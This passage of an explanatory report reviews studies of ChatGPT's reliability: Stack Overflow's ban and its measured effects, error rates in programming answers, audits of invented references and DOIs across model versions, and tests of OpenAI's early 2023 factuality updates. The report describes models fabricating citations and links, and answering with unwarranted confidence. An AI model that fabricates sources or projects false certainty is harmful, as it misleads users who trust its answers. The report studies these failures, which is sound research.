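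Negotiations ended on 2 August 2023, and the moderators got most of what they wanted. Stack Exchange announced an interim policy that month, and Beaudette withdrew the May instruction as "obviously flawed in a number of ways" and apologized to moderators who felt it had accused them of racism. Under the policy, moderators could again act against posts they judged to be machine-written, if they could point to one strong sign or several weak ones when staff asked. The company also agreed to show a warning to anyone pasting text into the answer box.

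The signs stayed secret at the moderators' request, since a public list would help people evade detection. A moderator on another site in the network described them as common sense and close to earlier practice. The secrecy is reasonable, but it means outsiders cannot measure how often moderators accuse the wrong person. The interim policy was meant to stay in place until a working group of moderators, staff and users had settled on a permanent one.

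### How often the answers were wrong

Kabir and colleagues reported an error rate, which the moderators had not done. They took 517 questions from a March 2023 copy of the site's data, balancing widely read and obscure questions, questions from before and after ChatGPT's release, and questions about concepts, procedures and bugs. They pasted each question's title, text and tags into a new conversation in the free version of ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5.

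Two of the researchers then marked each sentence for errors, checking it against the accepted human answer, official documentation and tutorials. They practiced on small batches until their agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa (where 1 is perfect agreement), rose from 0.45 to 0.83, and then divided the remaining answers between them.

The researchers found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers. They counted an answer as incorrect if it contained even one wrong statement or misused term, so some of the 52% would still have solved the asker's problem.

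Of the incorrect answers, 54% contained what the researchers called conceptual errors, meaning that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question. One user asked why the file upload area on a web page was not working. The problem was in the page's code, and the human answer was to add an identifier to the input field. ChatGPT took the question to be about uploading a file and gave advice on file paths and finding the file on the computer.

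Fabrications fall mostly under what the researchers called factual errors, which included invented links and false claims about what a piece of software does. These appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers, or about 19% of all answers. Another 28% of the incorrect answers had faults in the code. Hardly any of those faults were syntax errors, which stop a program from running and which the computer reports immediately. Almost half were logic errors. In one case, ChatGPT wrote a loop that kept reducing a number until the program tried to divide by zero.

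The moderators probably faced a higher error rate than the overall one, because people chasing points in December 2022 were answering new questions, and ChatGPT did worse on these. Its answers contained errors for 58% of the questions posted after its release and 47% of the older ones. The gap between obscure questions (58%) and popular ones (45%) was similar. Kabir and colleagues attribute both gaps to how much ChatGPT's training data contained on the subject. SCOTUSblog's legal questions and the example of Kalai's dissertation suggested the same pattern.

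The study also differed from the site in ways that make the comparison looser. The researchers tested a version of ChatGPT from 2023, after OpenAI had announced improvements in factuality. They used only its first answer, whereas a conscientious user could have asked follow-up questions or picked questions that it handled well. But the moderators complained that most posters were not conscientious, so the first answer is probably a fair stand-in for what reached the site.

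A larger gap in the evidence is that Kabir and colleagues did not measure how often new human answers were wrong. They used accepted answers as a reference, which had already satisfied the people who asked. The study therefore supports the moderators' statement that ChatGPT's answers had a high rate of error, but it does not show how much higher that rate was than the rate for an average new human answer.

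The researchers also tested the newer GPT-4 on 21 questions chosen at random from those GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered 6 correctly. Because they included no questions that GPT-3.5 had got right, the test does not measure GPT-4's overall accuracy, but it shows that GPT-4 still got many of the same questions wrong.

### Code that runs and still fails

Programmers can test code by running it, which ought to make a wrong programming answer easier to catch than a wrong date. In *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, Zhong and Wang (2023) studied faults that running the code usually misses. They concentrated on application programming interfaces (APIs), the ready-made functions through which a program opens files, reads databases and so on. Most APIs have rules of use. For example, a program that writes to a file should close it afterward and be prepared for the write to fail. Code that ignores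 the rules often works on the programmer's own machine, then crashes or loses data weeks later.

Zhong and Wang asked several models to write code for 1,208 Stack Overflow questions about 18 common Java interfaces. They wrote a checker that compared the order of operations in each answer with 41 rules from the interfaces' documentation, without running the code. GPT-4 broke at least one rule in 62% of its answers, and GPT-3.5 in 50%.

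Part of the difference arose because GPT-3.5 produced more answers that would not compile, meaning that a computer could not turn them into a working program. The researchers counted these separately. But even among the answers that did compile, GPT-4, the stronger model, broke the rules more often, 69% of the time against 63% for GPT-3.5.

The models followed the rules more often when they had a pattern to copy. When the prompt included a correct example that used the same interface for another task, GPT-3.5's misuse rate fell from 50% to 31% and GPT-4's from 62% to 49%. Stating the rules in words did not help GPT-3.5, whose rate was 52%. A novice asking for help would be unlikely to have a correct example to include.

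These numbers can't be compared with human performance on Stack Overflow, because Zhong and Wang kept only questions whose human answer there also misused the interface. They did this because they wanted questions that people find hard. For a rough idea of the ordinary human rate, they cite an earlier study that found misuse in 31% of the code examples in Stack Overflow answers. That is half of GPT-4's rate, but the earlier study used a more general, and presumably easier, sample.

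So the ban kept out ChatGPT answers with this fault, while many human answers with it stayed on the site. The human answers had the advantage that other programmers could read them, comment and vote, but how much protection that gave depends on whether readers notice mistakes.

### Whether readers noticed

Kabir and colleagues tested this with 12 programmers, 11 of them students. Each had 20 minutes to work through up to eight questions. Every question came with ChatGPT's answer and a human one, shown in random order with identical formatting. Participants could search the web and run the code, but not look the question up on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly.

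The participants failed to spot the incorrect answers 39% of the time. All of them ran code from at least one answer, but they averaged about two minutes per answer, which was too little time to check everything. Seven said ChatGPT's logical explanations and complete, easy-to-read solutions had led them to believe it.

Participants still preferred the human answer about 65% of the time and rated human answers more correct, at 4.4 out of 5 against 3.2. When they did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. But five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so someone choosing among them at random would have picked a wrong one about 63% of the time. In such a small group, the gap between 63% and 77% could be chance, and the safer conclusion is that participants' preference for ChatGPT's answers had little to do with whether the answers were right. People who rank answers to train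 a model face a similar task.

The experiment gives less support to the moderators' view that refuting a ChatGPT answer takes subject expertise. Six of the 12 participants attributed the errors they missed to their own lack of expertise, but the researchers found no significant relation between familiarity with a topic and overlooking an error. With so few participants, only a strong relation would have shown up. Participants also rated their own familiarity, and there may have been no experts among them of the kind the moderators had in mind.

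On Stack Overflow itself, more than one person reads an answer. If each reader independently missed a wrong answer 39% of the time, only about 6% of wrong answers would get past three readers. But a mistake that convinces one person is likely to convince the next, and early upvotes may reassure later readers. The true share must therefore be higher, though nobody in this literature has measured it.

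The researchers also compared the wording of 2,000 pairs of ChatGPT and human answers, and the results help explain why people found ChatGPT's wrong answers convincing. ChatGPT used 10% fewer tentative words, such as "perhaps", and 83% fewer fillers, such as "I mean", but not significantly more words of certainty, such as "always". Human answers also warned more often about a solution's side effects. ChatGPT did sometimes promise that a fix would certainly work, but it seemed confident largely because it expressed less doubt than people do.

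ChatGPT's answers were about 25% longer than the human ones on average, and 77% of them contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material. The padding alone added to moderators' work.

### What the ban did to the site

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study in the journal Information Systems Research, estimated the ban's effects using difference-in-differences. It took the change on Stack Overflow after the ban and subtracted the change on a comparison group, the Reddit forum AskProgramming, over the same period. If the two forums would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the difference is the effect of the ban.

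By this measure, Stack Overflow's answers became longer, more complex in language and more positive in tone after the ban, and received more upvotes. The character of the questions did not change. People posted fewer questions and answers, and there seemed to be fewer first-time contributors.

The researchers suggest that when a site restricts machine-written content, contributors work harder to show that they know their subject. They tested this using Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 and an experiment in which 440 people responded to scenarios. The experiment is the stronger evidence because it examines the motive directly, though people may behave differently on a real site.

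The ban came within a week of ChatGPT's release, so any change in December 2022 could be due to either. The main comparison subtracts the trend among Reddit's programmers, who also had ChatGPT, but this removes the effect of the release only if the release affected both communities equally. It apparently did not. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that questions on Stack Overflow fell markedly after ChatGPT appeared, while activity in comparable Reddit forums showed no detectable decline. They think that Reddit's stronger social ties kept its users there, and that people who went to Stack Overflow purely for information could get it elsewhere. If they are right, the fall in posts that *Unraveling the Impact* associates with the ban may be due more to ChatGPT than to the ban.

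The change in the answers also has other possible explanations. If ChatGPT took over the simple questions, the answers left on the site would be longer and more complex on average even if nobody had changed how they wrote. Some of the change after the ban could also be ChatGPT's text that moderators missed, since Kabir and colleagues found that ChatGPT's writing was longer and more positive than people's. The researchers' explanation may be correct, but the site's data fit all three.

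The fall in activity is easier to attribute. Burtch and colleagues estimated Stack Overflow's traffic without ChatGPT, using a weighted mix of other popular websites that had closely matched its traffic before the release. Afterward, the site had about a million fewer visitors a day than estimated, a loss of about 12%. A rule about who may write answers gives people who only read them no reason to stay away, which suggests that ChatGPT caused the decline and the ban contributed little, if anything. Burtch and colleagues caution that another event at the same time, such as the rise of a rival site, could in principle explain it.

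A second group of studies measured posting. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs counted about 60,000 questions and answers a week just before ChatGPT's release and about 40,000 six months later. Posting on Stack Overflow had already been falling, from around 110,000 a week in 2016, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute that existing decline to ChatGPT. *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024) relies on such a comparison, which confirms the fall but doesn't isolate its cause.

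del Rio-Chanona and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with four sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming sites for Russian and Chinese speakers, since OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The others were mathematics sites, because the free version was poor at advanced mathematics. Their model estimated a drop of 0.163 in the logarithm of weekly posts. That converts to 1 − e^−0.163, or 15%, averaged over six months, and the gap had reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. They consider 25% a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some users away from the comparison sites as well.

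This estimate combines the effects of the ban and the model, but the details point more to the model as the cause. The steady decline began about eight weeks after the release, which fits gradual adoption of a new tool better than a ban that took effect at once. The fall was also larger for programming languages with more public code for ChatGPT to have learned from. Deleting machine-written posts cannot push the total below its level before such posts appeared, so the ban could have done that only by driving people away.

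The company believed that it was doing so, through wrongful suspensions of newcomers. In a rough check using the same data, posts by people who had never posted before fell by about 8% relative to the comparison sites, less than in any other group. Suspending newcomers after their first answer would reduce posts in the next group, people with one to ten earlier posts, and posts in that group did fall by about 22%. But so did posts by people with 11 to 100 earlier posts, who were much less likely to lose an account over a misjudged answer. Suspensions may have driven away some newcomers, but they do not seem to have caused the overall decline.

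Burtch and colleagues, by contrast, inferred that newer users were the ones leaving, because the average age of the accounts asking questions rose after ChatGPT's release. The two teams may have counted different people as newcomers, since someone can hold an old account and never have posted. One team looked only at questions, while the other counted answers too. Both concluded that the site lost much of its activity to ChatGPT, but neither could tell how many of the remaining posts ChatGPT had written. If it wrote many, human posting fell by more than either team measured.

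## Audits of the references ChatGPT invented

References are easier to grade than programming answers because a cited work either exists or does not. In *Exploring the Boundaries of Reality* (2023), Athaluri, Manthena and colleagues had five people independently check 178 references from ChatGPT, and the checkers' results differed on only five points.

### How an audit works

To audit ChatGPT's references, Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, told it to act as an academic researcher and write a paper of about 2,000 words citing at least five scholarly works. They used 42 topics of the kind American colleges set in first-year writing courses, such as the original purpose of Stonehenge and the effects of Brexit on the British economy. They gave each topic to both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, starting a new conversation each time so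 that earlier replies could not influence later ones.

The 84 papers contained 636 references. Walters and Wilder looked for each one in Google Scholar, PubMed, the library catalog WorldCat and several other places. If they couldn't find a work, they browsed the journal issue that should have contained it and searched the publisher's website. This matters because no database is complete, and they would otherwise have counted real articles missing from the databases as inventions.

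The auditors then sort the references into fabricated, real but wrongly cited, and correct. *High Rates of Fabricated and Inaccurate References in ChatGPT-Generated Medical Content* (Bhattacharyya, Miller and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a short medical paper by ChatGPT that shows the difference. Two of the references in ChatGPT's paper, to Chen and colleagues and to Kwon and colleagues, cite works that do not exist. A third, to Telfer and colleagues, cites a real article with the correct authors, title and journal but the wrong year, volume, page numbers and PubMed number. None of the references in ChatGPT's paper was correct in every detail.

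Auditors sometimes have to use judgment, for example when ChatGPT gives the right authors but gets a few words of the title wrong. Walters and Wilder counted such a reference as real if both its title and its authors were close to those of an existing work. Other auditors use different criteria, which can change the results a great deal.

### One fabricated reference, piece by piece

In *The Role of ChatGPT, Generative Language Models, and Artificial Intelligence*, Eysenbach (2023) interviewed ChatGPT for *JMIR Medical Education* and then checked the references it gave. One was to an article called "Mobile Apps for Medical Education: A Review of Digital Medical Education Resources".

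The journal was real, and was the one publishing the interview. The title suited the journal, since it and its sister publications had published many very similar papers, but none with this title. ChatGPT also invented authors, an abstract and a critique of the article. It gave two digital object identifiers (DOIs), the permanent codes that publishers assign to articles and that open the article's page. Both worked, but one led to an article in *JMIR Medical Education* and the other to one in *JMIR Research Protocols*, and neither was about the topic.

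In an early audit of ChatGPT's answers to 20 medical questions, most of the fabricated references used the names of real researchers who had published on related subjects. *ChatGPT in medicine*, a review article, likewise reports that ChatGPT does not make up authors, and that searching for an invented title often turns up real articles with similar ones. A specialist may therefore recognize the author, the journal and the subject, and see no need to check that the article exists.

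A working DOI is weak evidence that a reference is real. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, found that a later model, GPT-4o, attached DOIs to 33 references it invented. Of these, 21 opened unrelated articles and 12 did not work. Publishers' numbering systems help explain this. A DOI consists of a publisher's prefix and a code for the article, and some publishers use a plain serial number as the code. A model that writes the right prefix and a plausible number can easily match another article from the same publisher. Links were also a poor sign in 2023, when Walters and Wilder found that GPT-3.5 included a link in 18% of its fabricated references and only 5% of its real ones.

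### Why the form comes out right and the work wrong

A language model writes a reference the same way it writes the rest of its reply, by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and nothing confines it to titles that exist. In Eysenbach's example, the conversation was about medical education, so the model was likely to name a medical education journal. The title consisted of words that often occur together in such titles. The model could reproduce the publisher's DOI prefix, which appears with every article from that publisher, but the digits after the prefix belong to a single article and may have appeared in the training data a few times or not at all.

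The model can learn the form of a reference from millions of examples, but it can learn which author and number go with a title only from texts that mention that work. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add in *GhostCite* that references are especially easy to imitate because they follow rigid templates.

In the audits, the numbers in a reference were wrong more often than the words, as we would expect if this explanation is right. In the references that GPT-3.5 wrote for Bhattacharyya and colleagues, the PubMed number was wrong 93% of the time, the volume and page numbers 64% and the year 60%. Among the real works that GPT-4o cited for Linardon and colleagues, 38% of the DOIs were wrong, compared with 15% of the author lists.

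Prediction alone can reproduce a passage that appeared often enough in training, just as it can finish the title "Romeo and Juliet". If this is how ChatGPT gets some references right, they should be to well-known works, and it should give them again when asked again. Walters and Wilder doubted that prediction was the full explanation. They argued that if ChatGPT only predicted text, one might expect all its references to be wrong, so perhaps it tries to recognize references and copy them exactly, and sometimes fails.

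Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models by making each request three times. References that a model gave in only one of the three runs existed 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave in at least two. The real works the models cited were also heavily cited elsewhere, with a median of about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in the same fields. Xu and colleagues likewise found that the titles that recurred most often were the best-known papers in each area. These findings can be explained without a separate copying mechanism, though they don't rule one out. A later section discusses a mathematical argument for a minimum error rate on arbitrary facts of this kind.

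Repetition is also a better check for users than asking the model whether a reference is real. Walters and Wilder cite several reports of ChatGPT answering that question wrongly. Xu and colleagues asked 13 newer models, with online search, to judge 100 references, half of them valid. The models were right 38% of the time on average, below the 50% expected from guessing.

### The audits of 2023

Later papers often cite Athaluri and colleagues for a fabrication rate of 16%, but 69 of the 178 references in their data, or 39%, were either invented or had a wrong DOI. The researchers had ChatGPT propose 50 research topics for medical students in India and write a research protocol on each, with references and DOIs. When it left out DOIs, they asked again and it supplied them all. Twenty-eight references (15.7%) had no working DOI and turned up in no search. Another 41 cited real works, but with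 DOIs that did not exist or belonged to other articles. Walters and Wilder list the fabrication rate as 17%, which is the result if one leaves out seven websites and three books.

The rate of invented references was far higher in the audit of 20 medical questions, which Walters and Wilder also list. Of the 59 references ChatGPT gave, 41 (69%) did not exist. The researchers had planned to judge how relevant the references were to the questions, but changed the plan once they saw that most were invented.

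On 12 April 2023, Bhattacharyya and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 for 30 short papers for a general audience, covering three themes (prevention, recent advances and healthcare disparities) in each of ten fields of medicine. They asked for each paper to include at least three references from Medline, the main database of medical journals, with their PubMed numbers. ChatGPT supplied 115 references. It had invented 54 of them, and only eight were correct in every detail.

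Walters and Wilder collected ChatGPT's papers in the first week of the same month. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 18%. GPT-3.5 made up 73% of the journal articles it cited, 70% of the book chapters and 23% of the books, though it cited only ten chapters. Nearly all the invented articles were attributed to real journals, but more than half of GPT-3.5's invented chapters came from books that did not exist. One GPT-3.5 paper contained a rare warning that its references were "sample bibliography entries" that did not represent actual sources.

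Mugaanyi, Cai and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 that summer on ten topics from the sciences and the humanities and found that 26 of the 102 references it gave did not exist (*Evaluation of Large Language Model Performance and Reliability for Citations and References*, 2024).

| Audit | When | Version | References | Fabricated | Real but wrongly cited | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athaluri and colleagues | Published April 2023 | ChatGPT (described as GPT-3) | 178 | 16% | 23% had a wrong DOI; other details not checked | Not measured |
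| Audit of 20 medical questions | Early 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 59 | 69% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Bhattacharyya and colleagues | 12 April 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 115 | 47% | 46% | 7% |
| Walters and Wilder | First week of April 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 222 | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| Walters and Wilder | First week of April 2023 | GPT-4 | 414 | 18% | 20% | 62% |
| Mugaanyi and colleagues | July–August 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 102 | 25% | 10%, ignoring DOIs | 65%, ignoring DOIs |

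Walters and Wilder reported wrong citations as a share of the real works only, so their last two columns are recalculated as shares of all references. In the audits of early 2023, ChatGPT wrote the references without web search.

### Why the rates differ so much

Small samples explain some of the spread. With 59 references, a measured rate of 69% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 57% to 80%. The corresponding range for Athaluri and colleagues is about 11% to 22%, so chance cannot explain the gap between the two audits. Chance could explain many of the differences within an audit, though. Bhattacharyya and colleagues found that ChatGPT had invented 9 of its 12 references in lung medicine (75%) and 1 of its 10 in immunology (10%). The 12 lung medicine references came from only three papers, and references in the same reply probably tend to be good or bad together, so the 75%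 figure is even less certain than a sample of 12 would suggest.

The choice of topic probably matters more. Athaluri and colleagues let ChatGPT pick its own, and it suggested well-researched subjects such as the effect of exercise on cognitive function. Mugaanyi and colleagues excluded niche subjects and also found a low rate of invented references. Linardon and colleagues tested the effect directly in June 2025 by asking GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of the references on major depression, which is heavily studied, 28% of those on binge eating disorder, and 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, which is much less well known. For binge eating disorder, narrowing the request from a general overview to digital treatments raised the rate from 17% to 46%. The legal questions and programming answers had shown the same pattern.

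The rates also depend on the kind of work cited, because GPT-3.5 invented books much less often than journal articles. Medical writers mostly cite articles, while an essay on purgatory can draw on books. Walters and Wilder's overall rate was 55%, but their rate for articles alone was 73%, close to the 69% from the 20 medical questions.

The age of the work also affects how often models invent references. Naser asked ten models for "recent and influential" references in some prompts and "seminal and foundational" ones in others. All ten invented more when asked for recent work, with rates of 74% for the recent prompts and 55% for the foundational ones. Recent papers have had less time to accumulate mentions, and some appeared after the model's training data ended. Xu and colleagues similarly found that 28% of the references that models dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated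 2025.

Auditors also define fabrication differently, and in Naser's data the definition greatly changes the rate. A program compared each of 69,557 references with three databases and gave the match a score out of 100, based mostly on the title. Naser counted anything below 80 as hallucinated, which gives an overall rate of 42%. With the cutoff at 65, the rate falls to 17%. To see which cutoff was more accurate, Naser had a model with web search look for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it judged 71 of them to be real. Most of the references that scored below 80 therefore seem to be real papers with somewhat garbled details. The 17% figure is the better estimate of how many references were invented in the sense used here, although Naser treats 42% as the main result.

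Audits also differ in whether they count references or whole answers, and in whether they let the model choose which works to cite or ask it for a particular one. For *AI misuse of retracted literature* (2025), Yao, Gu and colleagues described the conclusions of 93 retracted stem-cell papers, one at a time, and asked which study had reached each one. GPT-4o gave an invented reference in five answers, Grok 3 in 15 and DeepSeek-V3 in 82. Yet when Xu and colleagues let 13 models choose which computer science papers to cite, a slightly newer DeepSeek model had the lowest rate of invented references, at 14%. A model that can choose may stick to works it has seen many times, while one asked for an obscure paper has to recall it, admit that it cannot, or make something up.

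Naser also asked questions without requesting references, and the ten models gave none in 3,030 replies. Naser concludes that asking for references causes models to fabricate them. This holds for formal references, but the program that searched the replies counted only text with at least two features of a reference, such as an author and year, a journal name or a DOI. It would have missed a passing mention like the AAAS study that ChatGPT invented for Phil Davis, who had not asked for sources.

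### Newer versions of ChatGPT

Walters and Wilder's comparison is the clearest evidence of improvement in the early period, because they gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same topics in the same week. GPT-4's share of invented references was about a third of GPT-3.5's, and it listed nearly twice as many works per paper. But it did no better on book chapters, inventing 70% of them.

In June 2025 GPT-4o invented 35 of the 176 references (20%) it wrote for Linardon and colleagues, a slightly higher share than GPT-4 invented for Walters and Wilder two years earlier. The two studies covered different topics, and Linardon and colleagues asked for at least 20 references per review, while Walters and Wilder asked for five. A model asked for more references may run out of works it can cite accurately.

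Naser's audit allows a fairer comparison, between two small OpenAI models that received the same prompts without web search. With the strict cutoff, GPT-4o-mini invented 45% of its references and GPT-5-mini 11%. With the looser cutoff the rates were 17% and 9%, a smaller improvement. GPT-5-mini also gave fewer than half as many references, 3,555 against 7,824, and its real ones were to more famous works. Some of its improvement may have come from leaving out doubtful references rather than from knowing more papers. Newer models were not always better. Between versions 3.5 and 4.5 of Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest Claude model, the rate rose from 49% to 57% with the strict cutoff and from 19% to 23% with the looser one.

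Xu and colleagues got a much worse result for the full GPT-5 model, which invented 51% of 28,366 references. The rate was 93% in digital libraries. They required 10, 20 or 30 references at a time in each of 40 areas of computer science, including some with small literatures. A model that can recall only eight good papers when asked for 10 has to add two more, so the study tests how models behave under pressure to fill a list. It is less informative about what happens when a user asks for a few sources on a topic.

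*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) is the audit closest to ordinary use. In February and March 2026, five medical students used their own accounts to each ask the paid version of ChatGPT 70 questions about orthopedic treatment, with references. ChatGPT could search the web without being asked, but the researchers did not record when it did. They classed 195 of the 2,736 references (7.1%) as fabricated. The true figure may be lower, because they also counted real studies as fabricated if PubMed did not index them.

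They caution against reading the result as an improvement on GPT-4o mini, which had invented 7.9% of 2,556 references in an earlier audit on hip fractures. The difference is small and the conditions were not the same. The earlier rate is also far below the 45% Naser found for GPT-4o-mini. Naser used a strict cutoff, tested models without web search, and included subjects such as structural engineering, where models did worst. A fabrication rate for a version of ChatGPT therefore means little unless the request that produced it is also known.

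| Audit | Model | Web search | References | Fabricated | Correct in every detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o, June 2025 | Not stated | 176 | 20% | 44% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-5 | Tried with and without | 28,366 | 51% | Not measured |
| Naser | GPT-4o-mini | Off | 7,824 | 45% (17% with looser cutoff) | Not measured |
| Naser | GPT-5-mini | Off | 3,555 | 11% (9% with looser cutoff) | Not measured |
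| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, February–March 2026 | Available, use not recorded | 2,736 | 7% | 49% |

### Fewer inventions, many wrong details

Of the references in the ChatGPT-5 audit, 49% were correct in every detail, 44% cited real works but had at least one error, and 7% did not cite real works. The PubMed number was wrong in 37% of references, the title in 31%, the page numbers in 27%, the volume in 26%, the journal in 19%, the authors in 16% and the year in 7%. Of the 350 replies, 28 contained no errors.

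If errors in the seven details were independent of one another, the share of perfect references would be the product of the seven rates of success:

0.63 × 0.69 × 0.73 × 0.74 × 0.81 × 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.15

The actual share of perfect references, about half, was more than three times as high, so the errors clustered. The other references averaged more than three wrong details each. Bernstein and colleagues report that when ChatGPT got the journal wrong, it usually got the volume and pages wrong too. It also merged the titles of similar studies and listed researchers who had worked on related ones. References to studies with distinctive titles seemed to be more accurate. These errors look like products of the same process that invents whole references, except that the model retained enough information to point to a real work.

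These errors do less harm because a reader can usually find the work from its title and authors. But Bernstein and colleagues did not check whether the cited work supports the claim, and they describe their 49% figure as an upper limit on how many references a doctor could rely on.

Web search nearly eliminated invented references in one test, but most references were still faulty, even though a model that finds an article's record can copy its details. Hell, Vovk and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, tested three tools from mid-2025 on eight research projects in physics and astronomy. The tools, all able to search the web, were ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT's Deep Research mode, which carries out many searches before writing a report, and Google's Gemini. Of the 701 references they produced, only 3% were fabricated,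 but 64% cited a real paper with at least one wrong detail, counting a wrong link as an error.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, set an easier task. They gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of each of 931 real papers and asked for the full reference, with search switched on. The models invented 1.8% of the missing details, left out 10% and got others partly wrong, so only 51% of the references were fully correct. For GPT-5, 60% were fully correct for highly cited papers and 23% for papers from 2025 and 2026. If the models had copied what they found, a paper's age and fame should have made little difference. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory, though they also found signs that search engines had not yet indexed the newest papers well.

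A model with access to search may also fail to use it. GPT-5 skipped the search for 12% of the highly cited papers, even though the researchers had turned on a setting meant to force one. This could be one reason Xu and colleagues found that offering online search made no consistent difference to how many references their models invented.

Language models can invent web addresses as well as DOIs. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links cited by ten search-equipped models and research tools. They classed a link as invented if it was dead and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page. By this measure, between 3% and 13% of links were invented, including 3.5% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 8.8% for a version of GPT-4o built for search. The archive is incomplete,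 so some of these addresses may once have worked.

Both teams got better results by adding a check that did not depend on the model's memory. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a small program that tests links and let it replace the ones that failed, and the share of dead links fell from 16% to 0.6%. Rao and Callison-Burch had the models revise their references against records from publishers' databases, which raised the share of fully correct references from 51% to 78%.

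The newest model in these audits did well without such help. Hell and colleagues repeated one of their eight searches with ChatGPT Pro 5.5 in 2026 and found no invented references or wrong details. They capped each search at 50 references, and finding no errors in 50 would still be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. But the mid-2025 tools had got at least one detail wrong in about two-thirds of their references, so such a large improvement is very unlikely to be due to chance.

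## OpenAI's updates of December 2022 and January 2023, tested before and after

Most audits of ChatGPT's references date from April 2023 or later. By then OpenAI had updated the model several times and had twice announced that it was more factual. In the winter of 2022–23, two groups of researchers each tested ChatGPT's mathematics before and after the update of 30 January 2023. Their results are the closest thing to an outside check on OpenAI's claims.

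### What OpenAI announced

On 15 December 2022, two weeks after the launch, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that ChatGPT was "now less likely to refuse to answer questions". On 9 January it described the model as "generally better across a wide range of topics", with "improved factuality". The full entry for 30 January was "We've upgraded the ChatGPT model with improved factuality and mathematical capabilities."

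The December update made the model more willing to answer, which can conflict with the January updates' aim of making it more accurate. Suppose a chatbot answers 70 of 100 questions and declines 30. If an update makes it answer 20 of those 30, and half of the new answers are wrong, its users get ten more correct answers and ten more fabrications. OpenAI had reason to accept some more fabrications, since it had found that a more cautious model also declined questions it could answer.

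OpenAI did not explain how it had changed the model, what data it had used or what it meant by factuality, and it published no scores with any of the three announcements. In *OpenAI releases ChatGPT update for improved factuality and math skills* (2022), The Decoder guessed that OpenAI had fine-tuned the December version on user feedback, because co-founder Sam Altman had announced such a step on Twitter earlier that month. OpenAI was collecting feedback through a trial of a daily message limit, in which users could extend their access by giving feedback to ChatGPT. The Decoder noted that no further information was available when the 30 January update came out.

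OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, published in March 2023, includes a chart of how three earlier versions of ChatGPT performed on nine tests of factual accuracy, and says that the GPT-3.5 models had been "improving with continued iteration". This gives some support to the January claims. But OpenAI wrote the tests itself, and the report's text does not date the three versions, so a reader cannot tell which announced update a gain came from.

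### The same mathematics questions on two versions

In *Mathematical Capabilities of ChatGPT* (2023), Frieder, Pinchetti and colleagues tested the 9 January version and then the 30 January version on the same 709 questions. The collection, called GHOSTS, includes exercises from graduate textbooks, proofs with a missing step, olympiad problems, integrals, and requests to state or recognize a definition. The researchers, whose qualifications ranged from master's degrees to professorships, rated every answer by hand from 1 to 5.

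The researchers scored replies from 1, which meant that the reply missed the question altogether, to 5, which meant that it was completely correct. They set the pass mark at 3.5. They illustrated the scale with the prime divisors of 111, which are 3 and 37. An answer of 8 and 6 would earn a 2, because ChatGPT understood the question but got it entirely wrong. An answer of 3 and 6 would earn a 3.

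The 9 January version averaged 3.20 and the 30 January version 3.29. Ratings varied a lot within each version, with a standard deviation above 1.2. If we treat the two sets as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 0.13, so chance could account for the whole gain. Comparing the versions question by question would narrow that margin. Even if the gain is real, it is equivalent to one extra point on one answer in eleven.

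The average score was stable, and the two versions earned about the same number of 4s, but fewer than half of those 4s were for the same questions. ChatGPT's replies vary from one attempt to the next, and the researchers asked each version each question only once, so these differences don't establish that the update improved some abilities and damaged others. They would have needed to put the questions to the 9 January version twice to find out how much the scores on individual questions change without an update.

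ChatGPT did best on questions that called for recall. When the researchers described a mathematical object and asked for its name, the 9 January version averaged 4.30. It averaged 2.51 on the integrals, and gave the integral of x²/2 as x³/3 instead of x³/6. For several integrals it claimed with complete confidence that no formula existed, although every integral in the set has one. None of its answers to the olympiad problems earned a 5.

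Frieder and colleagues also noted that ChatGPT and its successor GPT-4 almost never expressed uncertainty, even when an answer was completely wrong. Asked whether two versions of a statement in different notation were equivalent, ChatGPT said yes without qualification, while Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, replied, "I think they are equivalent, but I am not sure." A few exceptions came from the olympiad problems, where ChatGPT sometimes remarked that a method would work but would be hard to carry out. After the update of 30 January, users therefore faced about as many mistakes as before and had no better way to spot them.

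### A thousand word problems

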